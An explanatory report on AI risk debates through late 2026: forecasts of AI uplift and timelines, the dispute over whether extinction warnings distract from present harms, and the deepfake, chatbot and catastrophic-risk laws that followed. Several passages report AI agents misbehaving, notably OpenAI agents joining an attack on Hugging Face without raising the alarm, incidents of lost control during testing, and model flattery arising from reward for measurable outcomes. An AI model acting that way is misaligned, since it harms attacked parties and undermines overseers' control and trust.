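| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time forecasters overestimated AI. The overall median of 27% implied about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. Raising every forecast in response to the benchmark results would have made these forecasts even less accurate.

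The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off. Parry and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold generally because the groups were small and the difference between superforecasters and experts was not statistically significant. The virologists mainly misjudged how well novices would do, rather than how much AI would help them. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 1.3 (40 ÷ 30), while the superforecasters expected it to double. In the trial, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, so the virologists were arguably nearer on AI's effect.

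The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. The middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread among people who study the subject.

Three months later, after learning the trial's result, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore raise their estimate less than fivefold. The smaller increase is reasonable because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and AI help for novices would barely change the number of accidents at professional laboratories.

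Forecasting probably helps most with catastrophic risks when forecasters state in advance how much a particular result would change their minds, as they did here. Nobody can check the 0.3% estimate, but a later trial can show whether the result occurs. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### Earlier dates for advanced AI

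Estimates of when AI will overtake people have changed much more than estimates of the probability of extinction. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047, but it was 2116 for a nearly equivalent question about every occupation instead of every task.

Analysts derived the 2047 date from the forecasts of respondents who did not agree on it. Each respondent gave a few dates and probabilities, and the analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pointed out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

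*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superhuman soon afterwards. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised the estimate to about 75%.

The group's dates then moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately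 slowed development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If speed-ups multiply, AI's contribution is:

**2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.7**

AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a rate predicted in the scenario for five months later. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation with 1.3 gives only about 1.2. Because the forecast depends heavily on such an uncertain estimate, it could easily move back again.

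Others also shortened their timelines that month. Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its results in mathematics. Forecasters in this small field follow the same evidence and read each other's work, so these changes do not independently confirm one another.

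In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work. But he also gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These estimates for the next few years differ by a factor of two or three, much less than estimates of the risk of extinction do.

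### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They held that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory of how the event comes about, as astronomers have for asteroid impacts. AI has neither, so estimates rest on personal judgement, and expressing that judgement as a number makes a guess look like a measurement. They thought governments should not impose large burdens on people on the basis of such estimates.

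The tournament's results support much of this. If accuracy on checkable questions does not help identify whose extinction estimate to trust, officials have no good way to choose between 0.4% and 3%.

Grace replied that governments have to guess how dangerous AI is, whether they regulate it or leave it alone. She would rather they rely on the stated guesses of many informed people than on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also thought the survey had disproved the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. She accepted that the figures were rough and said they should prompt more careful study.

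How much the uncertainty matters depends on the policy. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With 8 billion people at risk, the expected number of lives saved is:

- at 0.4%: 0.1 × 0.004 × 8 billion = 3.2 million
- at 3%: 0.1 × 0.03 × 8 billion = 24 million

A cheap rule would be worth adopting under either estimate, so officials would not need to decide which was right. But if the true risk were a million times lower than 3%, as some of the graduates' answers to the reworded question would suggest, the same rule would save 24 people. The example also assumes someone knows the rule would cut the risk by a tenth, which is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

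Harms that have already happened can justify inexpensive measures, such as testing models and investigating incidents. A government considering something as costly as halting the training of more capable models will find it hard to avoid estimating the probability of catastrophe, because someone who puts it at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 10% could reasonably reach opposite decisions.

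## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some doubters thought the warnings about extinction were themselves harmful. In 2023 they argued that attention to a speculative future diverts money, legislation and news coverage from harms people already suffer, such as biased software, exploited labour, surveillance and abuse. They also accused AI companies of talking up the danger to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out rivals.

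### The distraction charge

The pause letter of March 2023 cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of the people who wrote it objected to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-made media, but complained that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. The harms they named were companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Their complaint was overstated, since the letter's signatories had asked about propaganda and lost jobs. But one of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active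 harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The journal Nature took the same side in a June 2023 editorial, which described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as not constructive (reported in Price and Connelly's 2023 reply, *Nature and the Machines*). As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial argued that talk of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

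Lazar and colleagues argued that harms already under way should come first, because they believed most people who signed the extinction statement thought runaway AI was some way off. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of handling present AI. Both points are consistent with extinction being possible. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the statement, agreed that it would be reckless to ignore present harms, but thought it just as reckless to attend only to them, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

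### Testing it on the public

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is a causal one, that those harms would have received more attention without it. Measuring how much attention each topic gets is not enough to test this. If newspapers ran 900 articles on present harms and 100 on extinction one year, then 2,000 and 1,000 the next, present harms would fall from 90% of the coverage to 67%, even though the number of articles about them more than doubled. The extinction stories would have crowded out present harms only if editors would otherwise have run more than 2,000 articles on them.

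*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

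The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
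| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of comparisons. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so at the usual 5% threshold three or four could look significant by chance. The −0.42, the only sign of distraction, fell just short of significance. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably due to chance. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

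The experiment is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, and they could rate both kinds of harm highly. The experiment also added extinction stories to what people already knew, whereas an editor who runs one may have to drop another story.

### Coverage, research and money

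Extinction has not dominated news coverage of AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to list the negative effects of AI described in each. Of six kinds of risk, societal risks came up most often and existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. The ranking combines articles from before and after the warnings of 2023, so it cannot show whether those warnings reduced coverage of other risks. The researchers also could not read nearly three-quarters of the articles they had selected, because of paywalls and missing pages.

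Campaigners have had limited success in getting the public to worry about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, and that hearing about nearer problems, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised people's concern more.

AI safety and AI ethics produce about the same number of conference papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword. They counted 2,874 on AI safety, which studies loss of control and extinction along with more ordinary failures, 2,959 on AI ethics, which studies bias, fairness and accountability, and 609 that mixed the two. If safety research had displaced work on present harms, the totals would probably be less even, though conference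 papers leave out much of what companies do internally.

Some groups that work on present harms also raised more money after the warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which increased the yearly amount from $114,000 to about $443,000. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But interest in every aspect of AI was surging, and these groups might have raised more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

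Swoboda and colleagues reviewed evidence of this kind and found the distraction charge "largely unsupported". One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their examples show that present harms kept receiving attention, so talk of extinction did not crowd them out completely. They accepted that some distraction was possible, for instance if money for removing bias from training data went to methods for preventing extinction instead.

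### Lawmakers' time

The charge of crowding out is strongest where time is limited. A legislature can hold only so many hearings, and Andrew Ng warned that leaders in Congress and the White House had "limited bandwidth" for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments bear on this only indirectly. They are evidence that talk of extinction doesn't make voters care less about bias, and politicians have more reason to act on bias when voters care about it. But politicians may also take up a subject because executives or advisers brief them on it, whatever voters think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes public concern from policymakers' attention, and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

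The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of a real trade-off. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers answered that other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms. A House of Lords committee later concluded that fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

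Governments sometimes neglected present harms for reasons other than talk of extinction. The American attorneys general who wrote to Congress about child safety, for example, blamed a focus on national security and education. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks.

### The charge of hype and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng argued that large companies were stoking fear to get licensing and reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He thought the fear also benefited non-profits, which could raise funds to fight "phantoms", and individuals, who could earn speaking fees. Futurism reported that Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google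 DeepMind and Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen used an analogy from economics to compare the AI debate to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was immoral, and bootleggers supported it because they could profit from illegal sales (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen thought sincere people who feared AI were like the Baptists and were giving cover to companies that wanted a cartel.

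The mechanism is plausible because much of the cost of complying with a rule does not depend on a company's size. If tests and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. Makers of open-weight models could face a worse problem, because they could not follow a rule that required developers to monitor every user.

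One reply is that many who gave the warning had no AI product to sell. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, counted more than 100 AI professors among those who signed the extinction statement. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Academics can still gain attention and grants, and Gebru and colleagues described many of them as financially dependent on Silicon Valley.

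Companies have also fought regulation. Schneier and Sanders noted in *AI Risks* that large American companies had asked the European Union to exempt their general-purpose AI from its tightest rules. In *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*, Taylor (2023) reported that Stuart Russell blamed the technology sector for hampering regulation so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens". This counts against the idea that companies simply wanted more rules, but it does not rule out regulatory capture, because a company can support rules that burden its rivals while opposing those that burden itself.

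By 2026 the heads of three leading companies were asking for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a model's release, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. Start-ups and open-source developers would find any of these systems harder to deal with than the leading companies would, much as Ng had feared.

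Other events that summer fit the charge less well. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had joined Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in a letter supporting open-weight models. Days later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development, even though a slowdown would probably cost their employers money.

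### Why a motive does not settle the question

A person's motives affect how much weight their word deserves. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger were real, the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety, so anyone who distrusts the executive still has to examine the arguments and the test results. The same reasoning applies to the accusers. LeCun worked for Meta, which released open-weight models, and Andreessen's firm invested in start-ups that new rules might have burdened. Andreessen accepted that it was not enough to "impugn their motives", but he then described concern about AI risk as a cult.

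Ng also offered an argument that people can check. He multiplied his estimates of three probabilities: that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (under 0.1%), that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (under 1%), and that it gains the means to do so (under 1%):

**0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million**

He presented the calculation as an illustration. The second figure now looks overconfident, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face instead of raising the alarm. Other companies' systems might have behaved differently. Researchers could test that, but not whether Altman is sincere.

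### What the two camps share

Researchers who study AI's present harms rarely work with those who study its future ones. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Individual researchers were less divided, since 51% of the 4,564 with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

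*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) attributes most of the dispute to disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. Both sides think technology companies neglect their responsibilities because of competition and weak accountability. Attempts to bring the two sides together in 2023 included a workshop at Stanford and informal sessions alongside conferences. Some researchers on the ethics side wanted the other side to acknowledge first that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real.

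Ethics and safety researchers have practical reasons to cooperate. Both need ways to look inside a model, ethics researchers so that people can understand automated decisions that affect them, and safety researchers so that they can see how the model reaches its answers. Brauner and Chan argued that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other threats to humanity worse.

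Some of the harms critics named in 2023 share a cause, though the harms overlap more in their remedies than in their causes. Developers reward models for what they can measure, which helped produce both ChatGPT's flattery and the attack on Hugging Face. Deepfakes in election campaigns and sexual images of classmates arose differently, because people deliberately used the tools to make them.

| Remedy | Elections | National security | Children | Extinction |
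|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Will a tool fake a government memo? | Does a model help with weapons or hacking? | Do safeguards last through a long conversation? | Does an agent take access nobody gave it? |
| Incident reports | Covert influence operations | Intrusions; suspicious biology requests | Abuse images; dangerous advice | Agents that act against instructions |
| Separate defences | Editors who check contributors | Fast software fixes; human control of nuclear launches | Fingerprint lists; age checks | Reliable ways to shut systems down |

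The remedies conflict over open-weight models. Restricting these models could slow hackers and people who make sexual images of children, and would keep the most capable systems where someone can switch them off. It would also leave a few large companies in control of those systems, and concentrated power was one of the three harms that Gebru and colleagues said the pause letter ignored.

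## Which of the fears became law

By December 2026 governments had adopted binding rules to address many of the fears of 2023, but some of these rules are much stronger than others. In the United States, publishing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent can lead to prison. More than half the states regulate election deepfakes, though judges have struck down three of these laws. The laws on catastrophic risks mostly require a few large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

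### Election deepfakes

MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 states with laws on such content in July 2026. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted at least 29 a month earlier. Most of the laws only require a label on fakes that show a candidate saying or doing something they did not, and many apply only in the last 90 days before an election. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive fakes even if they are labeled.

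The time limits leave large gaps. The Texas ban covers only the last 30 days before an election. FiftyPlusOne reported that Citizens for Sanity announced a six-figure buy on 9 June, almost five months before the vote, for an ad showing a fake Talarico singing in a dress. Many of the laws also apply only to fakes made to hurt a candidate, and intent is hard to prove.

California tried to go further with two laws in September 2024. AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue over it, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove such material. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued minutes after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the laws, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. He had posted a video in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire".

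In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in eastern California struck down AB 2839. He applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest. But the law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate and not flattering ones, and he considered this discrimination by viewpoint. The law was also more lenient toward candidates and broadcasters than toward ordinary users, and it required only that harm be "reasonably likely". Mendez thought the state should have relied on fact-checking and replies from other speakers. He also rejected the requirement to label parodies, because a label would "kill the joke".

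This reasoning could threaten laws in other states, because many of them also single out fakes that harm a candidate. Lawmakers presumably did this to leave harmless material alone, but Mendez counted it against them. Other judges do not have to follow his ruling.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he ruled it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. The state kept a narrower law, AB 2355, which makes political committees label their own AI-generated ads.

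Hawaii lost a similar case in January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Minnesota's ban is still in force, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* reports that an appeals court refused to block the ban in February because of problems with the plaintiffs' standing and the urgency of their request. Earlier in the case, the trial judge threw out a declaration by one of the state's experts because it cited sources that AI had invented.

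No federal law requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) voted in September 2024 not to write a rule on it. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that existing law bans certain kinds of fraud by any means, including AI. Candidates and their agents may not pretend to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and nobody may pretend to represent a campaign to raise money. The first ban doesn't cover independent groups such as Citizens for Sanity.

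### Sexual images and companion chatbots

The Take It Down Act is the strongest American law to come out of these fears. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, real or AI-made, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children.

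Platforms had another year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). The FTC enforces this part, and its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who had more than 100 AI models on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty*. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that he was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Most of that time was probably for his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

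The act deals with images only after someone has posted them, and a whole school can see a picture within 48 hours. Minnesota instead banned AI "nudification" tools. The ban passed by 197 votes to 1 and took effect on 1 August 2026. Grok's developer, xAI, sued five days earlier. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the court refused twice to suspend the law. The judge thought that a company that feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, so we can infer little from the refusal about whether the ban violates free speech.

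Before 2023, federal law already covered some AI-generated CSAM, including photographs altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act and obscene images of invented children. States have since added their own laws. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found that the number of states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in about six months.

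The Constitution limits even laws against obscene AI images of children. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for keeping such images of invented children in his home, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material. The charges for producing the images and sending them to a minor went ahead.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The families suing OpenAI over earlier deaths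 have to rely on general product and negligence law.

The same day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have banned companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. He thought the bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

### How the law defines a catastrophe

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 contained the first binding American rules on catastrophic risk from AI. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need Congress's approval, because Congress had never put the rules into law.

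The European Union's AI Act has lasted longer. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

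A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. It lists four risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and required them to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest models although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It also covers only the largest models but requires much less of their developers.

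| Law | Harm it defines | Developers covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
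| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, with some exceptions | Replaced by amendments |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm at scale, with no number | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

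SB 53 sets its damage threshold far below the disasters critics feared most. The threshold is $1 billion, a thousandth of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Election propaganda would not count, however much damage it did.

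The definition also includes a version of marginal risk, because it leaves out dangers from information that people could find in much the same form without a language model.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's law has a shorter usual deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, and a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, $3 million.

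Neither California nor New York forbids developers to release a dangerous model. California's SB 1047 would have imposed such a ban, but SB 53 left it out, and New York removed its version when the legislature and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on amendments.

### Attempts to override the states

AI companies and their allies in Washington have tried to replace state laws with a single national standard, or with no standard at all. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one also asked for a proposed federal law that would override the states, with an exception for child safety.

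In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

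Senate negotiators then went further on both overriding state laws and regulating AI companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by December, so SB 53 still applies.

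### What became of the voluntary promises

The White House commitments of 2023 were a stopgap until regulation, but Congress never passed any, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they publicly disclosed about keeping the commitments. The average score was about half the available marks, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights. A company could have good security without publishing the details, so a zero doesn't prove that it broke its promise.

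California now requires large developers to have a safety framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Each company still writes its own framework and can change it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

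Nine months later Anthropic did delay training its next model, by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks:

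**2 ÷ 42 ≈ 5%, and 3 ÷ 42 ≈ 7%**

A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. But the estimate measures only the time gained. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, the delay could reduce the risk by more than a gain of two or three days would suggest. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has done this.

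### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. The suit relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Under those laws, he did not have to prove a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

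The first claim is mainly about honesty. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court agrees that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, a voluntary promise could become enforceable after the company has made it. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be:

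**80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000**

That would be trivial for OpenAI. But if the court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it develops and tests models.

The nuisance claim is more unusual. Local governments in California once used the same doctrine to make paint companies pay for removing lead from old houses, but lead paint had already poisoned children. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, so Bonta has to persuade the court that OpenAI's practices endanger the public more widely. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone,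 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta's approach avoids the question of whether an AI agent can break the law. A federal appeals court touched on that question in August, when it ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing". Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, noted that the hard part is working out which person. California does not need to identify that person if it can show that OpenAI's own practices were unsafe or its statements misleading.

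### Why some fears produced stronger laws

Most states passed laws against election deepfakes despite weak evidence that deepfakes had changed an election, so the strength of the evidence does not explain which laws passed. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) found lawmakers in 25 states considering new proposals even after a 2024 campaign in which AI had done much less than they had feared. Politicians are the most likely subjects of these fakes, which may have made the danger seem more urgent to them.

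Visible victims probably mattered more. One of the girls from Westfield High School campaigned for the Take It Down Act, and few members of Congress wanted to vote against her. DU-CAID's analysis of state bills on AI-generated media similarly linked higher passage rates to concrete harm, identifiable victims and existing harassment and obscenity laws that lawmakers could build on. But large technology companies also put up little opposition to the act, and several supported it, so we can't tell from the vote which factor mattered more.

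Events in California in September 2024 make it slightly easier to separate the effect of sympathetic victims from that of industry opposition. Newsom signed the election deepfake laws on September 17 and vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. Neither the deepfake laws nor SB 1047 had victims as easy to picture as the girls from Westfield, but SB 1047 would have imposed costly duties on some of the state's largest companies. Its successor passed after lawmakers removed the duties those companies disliked most. Industry opposition therefore seems to explain much of why the catastrophe laws are weak, though Newsom also doubted the evidence.

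Constitutional limits mostly affected laws after they passed. American courts give political speech some of their strongest protection, and an election deepfake is political speech even when it is false. Laws that require companies to disclose information have done better in court so far. A court refused to block a California law on disclosing training data, and xAI has appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. SB 53 also consists largely of disclosure requirements, which may help it survive a challenge.

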